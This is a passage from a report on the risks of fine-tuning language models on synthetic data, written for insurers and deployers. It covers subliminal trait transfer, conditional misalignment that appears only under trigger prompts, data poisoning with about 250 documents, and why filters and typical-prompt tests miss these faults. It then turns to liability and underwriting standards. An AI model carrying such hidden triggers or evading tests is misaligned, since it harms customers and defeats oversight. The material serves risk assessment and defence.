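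Traits may pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a teacher model with a preference, such as a liking for the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions. A filter removed every answer that seemed to hint at the preference, but unrelated models trained on the remaining answers still picked it up. Later readers could often spot faint traces of the preference in those answers, which would suggest that the filter had failed more than that the signal was hidden. The distinction hardly matters to a deployer, since its own filter is unlikely to be better.

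### What this means for a company that uses synthetic data

The danger is greatest when the teacher is an altered version of the student's own base model. Suppose a lender fine-tunes an open Qwen model on its old correspondence, has it write 20,000 practice conversations, and later discovers that the model steers customers into loans they cannot afford. The lender deletes the model but keeps the conversations, because they read well and a reviewer has removed anything about unaffordable loans. It then trains a fresh copy of the same Qwen model on them. This setup is close to the laboratory conditions, and the new assistant might also steer customers into unaffordable loans.

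Buying the data from a specialist leads to the same problem if the specialist's model and the deployer's share a base model. This can happen by chance because a few open-weight model families are so popular, and the buyer may not know which model generated the data.

Using an unaltered base model to teach a copy of itself is safer because the teacher has no new trait to pass on. In the letter-counting experiment, a control student trained on the base model's own answers got no better at counting. But Africa and Mani found that training a model on its own outputs can still change its behaviour. They took open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that already had a known fault and trained them to agree with themselves, mostly on new answers the models wrote themselves. This generally reduced emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy, which here means the habit of confirming a user's wrong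 answer. A lender's assistant with that habit might tell a borrower that a mistaken repayment sum was correct.

Even data written by people can carry a model's preference if a model chose which examples to keep. Feng and colleagues tested this with pairs of existing answers, one marked as better. A model with a hidden bias selected the pairs that best fitted the bias, and student models trained on the selection sometimes acquired the same bias. Companies routinely use models to pick the best examples from a large archive, and few would call the result synthetic data.

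### Repairs that leave a trigger behind

The traits in these experiments may also stay hidden until a particular prompt is used. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on number lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With that prompt, the student named the wolf in up to 97.9% of answers. When they removed it, the rate fell to 13.0%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

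Harmful behaviour can depend on context in the same way, and common remedies may cause this. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three remedies for emergent misalignment. Each produced models that looked well behaved in the standard test but gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the bad training data.

One remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The models gave misaligned answers to the usual eight questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The team then added an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, as code might contain. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment appeared even with 5% insecure code. The 75%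 threshold from earlier work on insecure code looks much less reassuring after these results, because it may hold only for prompts unlike the training data.

The trigger can also be a topic. The same team trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. On a standard test that did not mention the sea, the model was as truthful as the original GPT-4o. A lender's archive might have a similar pattern if only the letters to customers in arrears contained bad advice. An assistant trained on it could do well on hundreds of questions about mortgages and savings and still treat people in arrears badly.

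Another remedy is to train the model further on good examples after the bad ones. Training GPT-4o on ten thousand helpful and honest conversations brought its misalignment close to zero on the standard questions. With the Python instruction, the rate was 0.41%, compared with zero for a model that had never seen the insecure code. This worked far better than dilution, but at a rate of 0.41%, a tester who asked 100 questions would probably miss the remaining misalignment.

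The third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction to the training examples that requests or excuses the bad behaviour. This is meant to make the model link the behaviour to the instruction and drop it when the instruction is absent. In one test, a model trained on answers that matched Hitler's biography called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the format of those answers. Inoculation cut this to almost nothing in most runs. But putting the inoculating instruction back ("When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character") raised the rate to close to 100%, and telling the model *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought out the persona at substantial rates. The results varied widely between training runs, so a deployer could not safely assume that its model would behave like one tested by someone else.

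The study also gives some support to the referee's suspicion that the teaching control in the original insecure-code experiment had confined the bad behaviour to messages resembling the training data. When Dubiński and colleagues put the test questions in messages about preparing a class, GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o, the original study's main model, did so only 0.3% of the time.

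All these experiments used artificial data, and the repairs reduced misalignment overall, so a deployer is better off using them. But the results make a clean test weaker evidence that a model behaves well. Companies tend to fine-tune on examples in the same format as their live system, with the same standing instructions and templates, so the condition that triggers the behaviour may be present in every customer's conversation and missing only from the test. The earlier estimate of 0.024 claims a year for the lender assumed that the condition was present in 1% of conversations. If the lender's own template is the trigger, the condition is present in all of them, and the estimate rises to about 2.4 claims a year.

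### Poisoned data

An attacker can deliberately create a triggered behaviour by slipping examples into the training data, and a large dataset does not necessarily prevent this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but about 250 were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish when given a trigger, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

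The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team fine-tuned existing models. The figure of 250 comes from tests of one harmless behaviour in models much smaller than today's best, so it is not a general threshold. In another of the team's experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened a planted behaviour. Researchers have also studied attacks through the public web more than how easily an outsider could get at a company's fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues mention outside contractors who supply examples as one possible route.

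A percentage is a poor measure of this risk. If 250 of 100,000 examples are bad and a reviewer reads 300 at random, the reviewer has about a 47% chance of seeing none of the bad ones. To catch one, the reviewer would also have to recognise it on sight.

Testing a suspect batch by itself can also mislead. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on examples poisoned to make it answer in German when a certain name appeared, and it never showed this behaviour. After they added clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German for up to 72% of prompts with the name. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples all contain both the task and the trigger, so training ties the behaviour to the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, so training ties the behaviour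 to the trigger instead.

The experiments used two small models and purpose-built data, and clean data on unrelated subjects usually had much less effect. But the results undermine a plausible form of assurance, in which a data supplier trains a model on its own data, finds nothing wrong and certifies the batch. The deployer will mix that batch with other data, and the supplier's test does not cover the mixture.

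### Why content filters and typical prompts miss these cases

A content filter looks for harmful or suspicious text, but subliminal learning may pass on a trait through data that contains none, such as lists of numbers or some ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a biased teacher model paraphrase text faithfully, then trained student models on the paraphrases. A person checking the paraphrases for praise of dolphins would have passed them all, yet the students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it.

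Other kinds of filter have also failed. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers used a standard blocklist of 403 offensive terms to remove words from what the student could learn directly, yet five toxic words on the list still became at least a thousand times more probable. The researchers had picked five words whose close relatives were mostly not on the list, so the test shows that such a filter can fail but does not measure how often. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that *data attribution*, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, is not a reliable filter for subliminal learning either. Wang and colleagues ran a harm classifier over their harmless but refusal-prone prompts and discarded every example it flagged, yet training on the rest still substantially weakened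 the refusals of three models.

Filters are still worth using against openly bad advice, which is probably the more common problem in a company's archive. Another defence is to add data from a trusted model. Clarke and colleagues cite work in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated subliminal learning, although their own results suggest that clean data can make the problem worse when a trigger is involved. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that mixing in trusted data reduced the unwanted preference but also the useful skills that the student gained. Inoculation prompting preserved the skills, but it worked well only with an instruction that named the unwanted trait precisely, which a deployer cannot write for a fault it does not know about.

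Testing the finished model with typical prompts has a different weakness. If a fraction q of prompts contain the trigger, and the model answers a fraction c of those harmfully, then

chance of seeing no harmful answer in n tests = (1 − qc)ⁿ

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger and the model answers a fifth of those harmfully. A tester who samples 5,000 typical prompts has about a 90% chance of finding nothing, while the lender with 200,000 conversations a year should expect four harmful answers. More tests would help here, but only because typical prompts sometimes contain the trigger. If the trigger is in the live system's template and the testers leave that template out, the trigger never appears in the test, and even a million clean answers would not show whether the model has the behaviour. Audits for hidden behaviour try to address this by looking for the trigger or examining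 the model's internals.

### What records of data origin can and cannot establish

Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking the origin of data and testing the model that wrote them may still work when filters do not. A good record shows which model and version wrote each batch, what base model it came from and what instructions it had. The deployer can then see whether teacher and student share a base and test the teacher directly, which is easier than searching its output for a trait that isn't visible in the text. If the teacher later proves faulty, the deployer also knows which batch to withdraw before retraining, whereas without a record it may have to discard everything.

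But a record cannot show that the data are harmless. A teacher may have a triggered behaviour that its tests missed. Even an accurate measurement of the teacher's trait does not reliably predict what the student will acquire. Tang and colleagues instilled a preference for bears in several teachers by training them on invented documents. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the start left the teacher's preference about as strong, but substantially reduced what passed to the student. They conclude that one must examine the teacher's training data as well as its behaviour. A deployer usually cannot do this when the teacher is a commercial model.

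A different base model on the record does not rule out transfer, as the occasional large rises in Tang and colleagues' table show. The record also depends on the honesty and care of whoever kept it, and it does not prove that nobody altered the files afterwards. If the lender lists a batch as "letters written by staff, 2019 to 2024", the entry may be true but omit the model that chose which letters to keep.

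## Who pays when a fine-tuned model causes harm

A liability insurer pays only what its policyholder legally owes, so an underwriter has to work out how much of a loss the applicant would owe and how much the other companies that helped make the model would owe. Suppose a consultancy writes 5,000 example conversations for a lender, which uses them to fine-tune a provider's base model through a cloud company's service. Six months later, the lender's assistant tells a borrower who is behind on her loan that she can skip three payments without penalty. She skips them, the lender repossesses her van, and she loses $60,000 of work.

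The borrower has a contract with the lender and has probably never heard of the other companies, so she will normally claim against the lender. The lender can then try to recover the money from those companies. An insurer that has paid the claim can usually do this in the lender's place, a right called *subrogation*. The value of that right depends largely on terms the lender accepted before it trained the model.

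### What model providers promise

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's damages, and often their legal costs, for a stated kind of claim. The large providers offer one for intellectual property. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic will defend a paying customer against a claim that the customer's authorised use of the service, or the resulting output, "violates any third-party intellectual property right". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contains a similar promise about output. Neither promise covers ruinous financial advice, libel or injury, so neither helps the lender pay the borrower's claim.

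Fine-tuning can weaken even this protection. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from "modifications made by Customer to the Services or Outputs" or from data the customer supplied. OpenAI's superseded *Business Terms* excluded claims arising from "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by anyone but OpenAI, but the services agreement it published in May 2025 mentions only "modification". A customer could argue that OpenAI dropped fine-tuning from the list deliberately, or that OpenAI did the modifying itself, on its own servers. OpenAI could reply that fine-tuning is plainly a kind of modification.

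OpenAI's separate indemnity for output seems to still apply after fine-tuning. Customers lose this protection if they have no right to use their "fine-tuning files", a condition that would be pointless if the indemnity excluded fine-tuned models. Google has a similar condition, according to the contract wording in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. Amazon apparently indemnifies at least some customised models. In August, ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded "Amazon Nova Forge Models" in Amazon's list of indemnified services. Nova Forge is Amazon's service for building customised versions of its Nova models.

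A deployer can lose the protection in other ways. OpenAI withdraws it from customers who disabled or ignored relevant safety features, and from those who combined the output with another company's products, as many business systems do. Anthropic bars customers from using its services to train competing models and does not indemnify claims that arise from a breach of the agreement. A deployer that trained on synthetic data from Claude should therefore check whether the agreement allowed this.

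Microsoft's conditions are the closest to an insurer's. Under its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, a customer that builds on the Azure OpenAI Service must instruct the model to avoid infringement, test its application for copied material, deal with any significant copying and keep the test report, which it must hand over if it asks Microsoft to defend it. Berry (2025), an analyst who covers Microsoft's licensing, judged that few customers would meet the conditions. An underwriter should therefore ask for the test report before giving any credit for the indemnity.

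### How liability caps leave the loss with the deployer

The lender could still sue the provider for breach of contract, but it would have trouble finding a breach. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation and makes the customer "solely responsible" for judging whether output is accurate and suitable. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and leaves the customer to decide where a person should review the output.

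Outside the indemnities and a few exceptions, both companies also limit what a customer can recover to roughly what it paid the provider in the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI kept this cap in the version of its agreement dated 1 January 2026. If the lender spent $20,000 on the model that year and 40 borrowers each lost $60,000, a completely successful claim would recover at most about 0.8% of the $2.4 million in losses. Both companies also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. The insurer should treat the expected recovery as zero when it prices the policy.

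A customer may even have to pay the model's provider. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI can require a customer to indemnify it against outsiders' claims related to the customer's own application. The cap does not apply to indemnities, so if the borrower sued OpenAI as well, the lender might have to pay OpenAI's legal fees and any damages without limit. Anthropic's narrower indemnity covers claims related to data the customer supplied or to use that breaks certain of Anthropic's rules, though a claim over a fine-tuned model could easily involve the customer's data. Many liability policies restrict cover for obligations the policyholder took on by contract, so a lender could owe this money and have no insurance for it.

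Some buyers get better terms. In its terms for US federal agencies, approved on 30 April 2026, OpenAI removed the indemnity that customers give it and lifted the cap on its liability for injury or death caused by its own negligence. Federal agencies are unusual customers, partly because US law restricts the open-ended indemnities they can give. But a large deployer may have negotiated similar terms, so the underwriter should read the signed contract rather than the standard one online.

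A deployer that downloads an open-weight model usually has less recourse against the developer. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which disclaims warranties and nearly all liability. Google's indemnity does not cover its open-weight Gemma models, since Google Cloud's list of indemnified services consists of Gemini and other hosted services.

A customer seeking compensation from the consultancy that wrote the practice conversations could face an equally restrictive contract. AWS, for example, makes its consulting customers "solely responsible for testing, deploying" and maintaining whatever its consultants provide or recommend. If the work was poor, the customer must complain within 90 days, and AWS will then either redo the work or refund the fee. If a latent behaviour first appeared after six months, the customer would be too late to claim either remedy.

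### What the courts have decided so far

These contracts do not bind the borrower, who never signed them. Her claim depends on the general law, and the best-known decision on a company's chatbot supports a claim against the deployer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of a passenger who had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

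The tribunal took Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal reached this decision without knowing how the chatbot worked. Under that approach, the borrower does not have to show whether the base model or the fine-tuning produced the answer, because the lender is responsible for what its assistant tells her.

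The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was tiny. The decision also rested on negligence, so a company may have a defence when the fault is a hidden behaviour. A lender that had thoroughly tested its assistant in the format of its live system could argue that it took reasonable care and that nobody could have expected it to find the trigger. That argument has been harder to make since *Nature* published the insecure-code experiment, because a court may now expect a company that fine-tunes models to know of the risk.

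American courts have considered claims against the companies that make the models. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and OpenAI had warned users about errors. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, along with a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a final ruling on either point.

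In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that screening software that Workday supplied to employers discriminated against him. In 2024, a federal judge in California let him pursue Workday as an agent of those employers. A firm that fine-tunes a model for others might face a similar argument, at least where the model takes over a task such as rejecting applicants.

None of these cases depended on a customer's fine-tuning, so they are only a rough guide to how a court would divide the blame for the borrower's loss, but they indicate how large claims might become. Trout and colleagues describe how the most serious AI incidents have escalated, from the invented refund policy of 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025 and 2026. For now, the deployer is the easiest defendant to reach, so an underwriter should assume the deployer will pay first.

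### When fine-tuning makes a company a "provider" in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model takes on these duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Even then, it has to document only its own changes and new data.

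Very few deployers will come close. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. If the lender trains a 27-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, that gives

6 × 27 billion × 5 million ≈ 8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. A third of that threshold is about 40,000 times the number of operations the lender used. Even the 200 billion tokens in Thomson Reuters's project would be 2% of the training data of a base model trained on 10 trillion tokens.

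CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, treats the threshold as a rule of thumb for judging whether a change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The amount of computation used is also a poor guide to harm, since fine-tuning on 6,000 examples was enough to make GPT-4o misaligned.

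More importantly for an insurer, the guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so a lender that is not the provider of a model can still be liable to its borrower under other laws. The Act is more useful to an underwriter as a source of information, because providers must tell companies that build on their models what kind of training data they used and where it came from. According to the European Commission, makers of free and open-source models may be exempt from this requirement unless the model poses systemic risk, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025.

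### Substantial modification under the new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, a date that the Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the AI Act did not change. But a directive works through national law, so in a country that adopts it late, an injured person may still have to rely on the older rules.

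Our borrower could not claim under the directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), loss of data, and damage to property, except property used only for work. She would have to rely on contract or negligence, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal to make negligence claims over AI easier. The directive matters far more to a clinic whose assistant recommends a dangerous dose, because that could injure or kill a patient.

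A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer itself. Product safety rules may define what counts as substantial. Where they do not, the change must meet two conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
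- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk.

Emergent misalignment would surely meet the second condition. The first is debatable, because a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service has obviously foreseen that customers will fine-tune, though perhaps not that a clinic's model would behave recklessly. Even if the clinic showed that the provider had foreseen the change, the clinic might still be liable, because the directive also counts anyone who develops a product, or markets it under their own name, as a manufacturer. The base model's maker can be liable as well, because the directive treats the base model as a component.

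Each company can then defend itself by blaming the other. A modifier is not liable if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This rule suits a machine with a new motor better than a fine-tuned model, because full fine-tuning can change every weight and even a small adapter affects the output as a whole. A component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the product that contains the component. If both defences fail, the patient can recover the whole sum from either company. Neither can use a contractual cap against the patient, but the provider's cap may still limit what the clinic can get back.

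When a company substantially modifies a product, the modified version counts as newly placed on the market. An assistant launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after fine-tuning in 2027, partway through an insurance policy priced on the old ones.

It is also unclear whether bad advice makes software defective, because no court has yet settled the point under the new directive. In 2021, the Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product, and under the new directive's preamble, information is still not a product. A clinic would rely on that ruling, while a patient would answer that the fault lay in the software that generated the advice.

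### What an uncertain cause costs the insurer

A claim over a fine-tuned model can raise two questions of causation. The first is whether the model's answer caused the loss, since a borrower, for example, might have missed her payments anyway. The second is what caused the model to give that answer, which matters when a lender seeks money from a supplier or argues that no reasonable test would have found the fault.

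The natural test is to ask the base model the borrower's question. If it answers properly, fine-tuning looks responsible, but the provider may still be partly responsible too. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code harmed some base models far more than others, so the outcome depended on both the data and the model. Repeating the training may not settle the matter, because results can differ between runs, and competent experts hired by each side could therefore reach different answers.

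This uncertainty may help the lender defend against a claim but also make the claim more expensive. The figures below, all invented, compare the borrower's $60,000 claim with and without a dispute about the cause.

| | Cause agreed | Cause disputed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the lender must pay | 70% | 50% |
| Expected damages | $42,000 | $30,000 |
| Lawyers and experts | $15,000 | $60,000 |
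| Expected cost of the claim | $57,000 | $90,000 |

With 40 borrowers, the insurer can spread the experts' fees across the cases, but the damages become harder to predict. If each case had an independent 50% chance of success, total damages would probably be close to $1.2 million. If one finding about the model decides every case, the insurer pays either nothing or $2.4 million. The average payout is the same, but the insurer needs more capital to be sure of paying.

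European injury claims may be harder to defend. Under the new directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must also presume them once the claimant shows that they are likely. The deployer then has to disprove a defect that its own engineers may not understand. If the deployer's policy covers defence costs, its insurer pays for searching the training data and test records.

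Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that arise from failures of an upstream model provider. Under such a policy, the lender would want to show its insurer that its own fine-tuning caused the harm, but it would have to blame the base model to recover anything from the provider.

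## What underwriters ask applicants to show

An insurer that covers the lender's assistant will usually pay first and recover little from anyone else, so it has good reason to examine the assistant before agreeing to terms. Trout and colleagues list what an underwriter needs to know about *agents*, which are systems that act with little or no human supervision. Most of the list also applies to any assistant that talks to customers.

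### What goes in the file

An underwriter first needs to know what the system does. The list covers whether customers use it directly, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how much of its work a person checks, and how open-ended that work is. Two systems with the same model and safeguards can carry very different risks if one trades shares for a broker and the other summarises documents inside a law firm.

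AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, suggests ways to measure how much harm a system could do. They include the largest transaction it can make, how fast it can make them, and how long staff would need to detect and stop an error. Multiplying these gives a rough ceiling on the direct loss from one fault:

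largest loss = value per action × actions per hour × hours until somebody stops it

Suppose the lender allows its assistant to waive fees of up to $500, a fault makes it do so in 20 conversations an hour, and staff take three days to notice. The lender could lose up to $720,000. Lowering the limit to $50 would reduce the maximum loss to $72,000, whatever the fault turns out to be. Limits on authority are therefore unusually good protection against latent behaviour, though they do nothing about bad advice, which has no transaction limit.

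Trout and colleagues think that some of the most useful information for underwriters is what the applicant's AI risk manager understands, has the power to do, and has done before. One test is whether the manager can explain the "rule of two", which allows an agent to do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and communicate externally or make important internal changes. The lender's assistant reads borrowers' messages and sees their accounts, so letting it change repayment dates would break the rule. A manager who understands this is probably a good sign, but the advice is based on judgement rather than claims data.

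The list has only one entry on training data, which covers the integrity of the data's origin and of the process that handles it. The entry doesn't mention fine-tuning or synthetic data, and a lender could answer it with one line saying that its data came from its own archive.

The technical safeguards include filters on inputs and outputs, limits on the rate of requests, a fallback if the model fails, and controls on what it can access. The underwriter should also ask how customers can reach a person and how often staff override the model, because if they never do, either the model is very good or nobody is properly checking it.

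Test logs should come from before launch and include failures. For each test, AIUC suggests recording the method, conditions, data, pass mark, limitations and result, then any repair and retest. The dates matter because a pass mark means much less if it was set after the results were known.

Incident records should cover near misses as well as losses. AIUC proposes classifying each incident by what failed, what harm followed, how the company found out and how long that took. It also recommends keeping inputs, outputs, retrieved documents, actions and human approvals instead of relying on the model's stated reasoning, which may not match how it reached an answer. These records would also help the lender after a claim, when somebody has to reconstruct what the assistant told a borrower and why.

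Finally, underwriters ask for change control records, which show who approved each version, what changed, and whether the company can return to an earlier one. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including a new model version, fine-tuning, different safety settings, and a new group of customers. The lender may not need to repeat every test, but it has to show which results the change could not have affected. That is hard after fine-tuning because its effects can spread widely.

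Trout and colleagues want two industry bodies, ACORD and the Lloyd's Market Association, to draft model application forms that collect this information. Until a common form is in use, a broker should describe fine-tuning and synthetic data even if the insurer's own form does not mention them.

An ordinary cyber insurance application is a poor substitute for evidence about how the model behaves. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally describes classifying 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. She judged that standard cyber controls, such as stronger logins or prompt software updates, would not plausibly have prevented or materially reduced the harm in 329 of them, and would have helped only partly in the other 28. Kenneally runs a company that aims to supply underwriters with better evidence, and public incidents are not a random sample.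 But the basic point is hard to dispute, because a secure login does not improve the advice a model gives a borrower.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC publishes its own standard, AIUC-1, which comes closer to a detailed set of underwriting criteria. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements, some of them optional. They fall into six groups:

| Group | Requirements | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
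| Data and privacy | 8 | Stop one customer's data reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Test resistance to malicious prompts |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful advice, bias and deception |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented facts |
| Accountability | 15 | Name who approves each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent use in cyberattacks or weapons development |

Testing is the most demanding part. At least every three months, outside experts must test for harmful answers, answers outside the system's intended scope, risks particular to the customer, invented facts and unauthorised actions. The standard also calls for simulated attacks on the system every quarter, and LRQA, an assurance firm piloting the standard, says these number in the thousands.

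Certification typically takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), written by an employee of the audit firm Schellman. AIUC, which writes the standard, looks for gaps, helps the company close them and then tests the system. An accredited outside auditor examines the controls, after which AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

The standard already has some influence in the market. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Lovable had become the first coding-agent platform with the certificate, which comes with underwriting at Lloyd's. In October, the American accountants' institute AICPA joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

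None of the 51 requirements mentions fine-tuning or synthetic training data. The first is a privacy requirement that a company have a policy on how it uses customers' data to train models. myctrl.tools' *Establish input data policy*, an unofficial guide to the requirement, lists the evidence a company can provide: terms of service, a privacy policy or a data-processing agreement, plus proof that it deletes data on schedule.

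A few other passages that touch on training data suggest separating customers' data during training, restricting access to the datasets, and describing where the data came from. The last suggestion is part of a requirement on transparency documents that AIUC describes as optional. The lender that trained a new assistant on 20,000 conversations written by its faulty predecessor could follow all of these suggestions and still have the problem.

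The requirement on approving changes has a similar gap. Its examples of changes that need approval are choosing a model, substantially rewriting the standing instructions, adding or removing safeguards, altering the customer's workflow, and other changes that move test scores up or down by, say, 10%. An auditor might well count fine-tuning as choosing a new model. But if the lender treats fine-tuning as routine maintenance and its usual test scores barely move, the lender could argue that it didn't need formal approval. The standard requires testing before launch only for changes that need formal review or approval, so the lender might skip that testing too. AIUC lists fine-tuning as a material change in its advice to regulators, so it could sensibly do the same in the standard.

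The quarterly tests partly make up for this, because they are run on the finished system and can catch harmful advice whatever its cause. An underwriter can give them substantial weight if the testers used the current fine-tuned version with the live system's instructions and templates. If the lender retrains the model in May, a certificate from April is only weak evidence about the new version.

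### How other standards compare

Many applicants will instead offer a certificate for ISO 42001, the international management-system standard for AI. It sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility, assess risks and review its work. Sigman describes the two standards as complementary, with ISO 42001 covering how a company governs AI as a whole and AIUC-1 covering a particular system.

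| | ISO 42001 | AIUC-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First published | 2023 | 2025 |
| Revised | Probably every five years or so | Quarterly |
| Systems covered | All machine learning | Systems built on language models, especially agents |
| Test scores needed to pass | None; the company must test reliability but the standard sets no pass mark | Set scores in standard evaluations |
| Invented facts | No specific requirement | Specific safeguards and outside tests |

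This comparison draws on Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for AIUC. They disclose this conflict of interest and list AIUC-1's disadvantages, including its rigidity, the burden on companies, and requirements that keep changing. They liken one approach to asking whether a car can stop within a certain distance, and the other to asking whether it has brakes. The first question is more useful to an underwriter who must estimate frequency.

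One ISO 42001 control is useful for a fine-tuned model, though. It calls for the organisation to document how it records the origin of the data in its AI systems throughout their life. A lender that applied this control properly would know which model wrote each batch of practice conversations. The certificate alone does not show that the lender did so for this assistant, so the underwriter should ask for the record itself.

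Other documents deal with training data more directly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, which also apply to makers of fine-tuned models, tell auditors to check dataset licences, contracts with data suppliers and the licensing of model outputs. Those checks could reveal that the lender had no right to train on another company's model outputs, but they would not detect a trait hidden in those outputs. In April 2025, China finalised a national standard for the safety of training and fine-tuning data. An underwriter elsewhere could not adopt it unchanged, because the draft translated as CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* treats censoring criticism of the Communist Party as part of safety.

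Trout and colleagues expect American courts to rely more on the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, because courts already prefer NIST's cybersecurity guidance to the ISO equivalent. The framework is voluntary and there is no certification for it, but a deployer may want to structure its file around it. If a borrower sues for negligence, a certificate will rarely decide the case, but the records behind it may help the lender show that it took reasonable care.

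### What a bank's risk team already has

A bank may already have much of this evidence. US regulators have had guidance since 2011 on *model risk*, the chance of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), jointly replaced that guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

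The new guidance calls for validation, monitoring, independent challenge, documentation and oversight of outside suppliers throughout a model's life, according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). For a credit-scoring model, an underwriter might therefore receive a statement of the model's purpose and limits, a validation report by people who did not build the model, and regular monitoring results. The validation report is probably the most useful because its writers' job was to find faults.

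The bank may have no such file for its fine-tuned assistant. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the OCC as saying that generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize banks for departing from it.

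The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the general expectations for risk management and governance still apply to generative AI, and that the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use it. But a bank can truthfully write "we follow the federal guidance on model risk" on an application even if nobody has validated its assistant, so the underwriter should ask for the assistant's own validation report.

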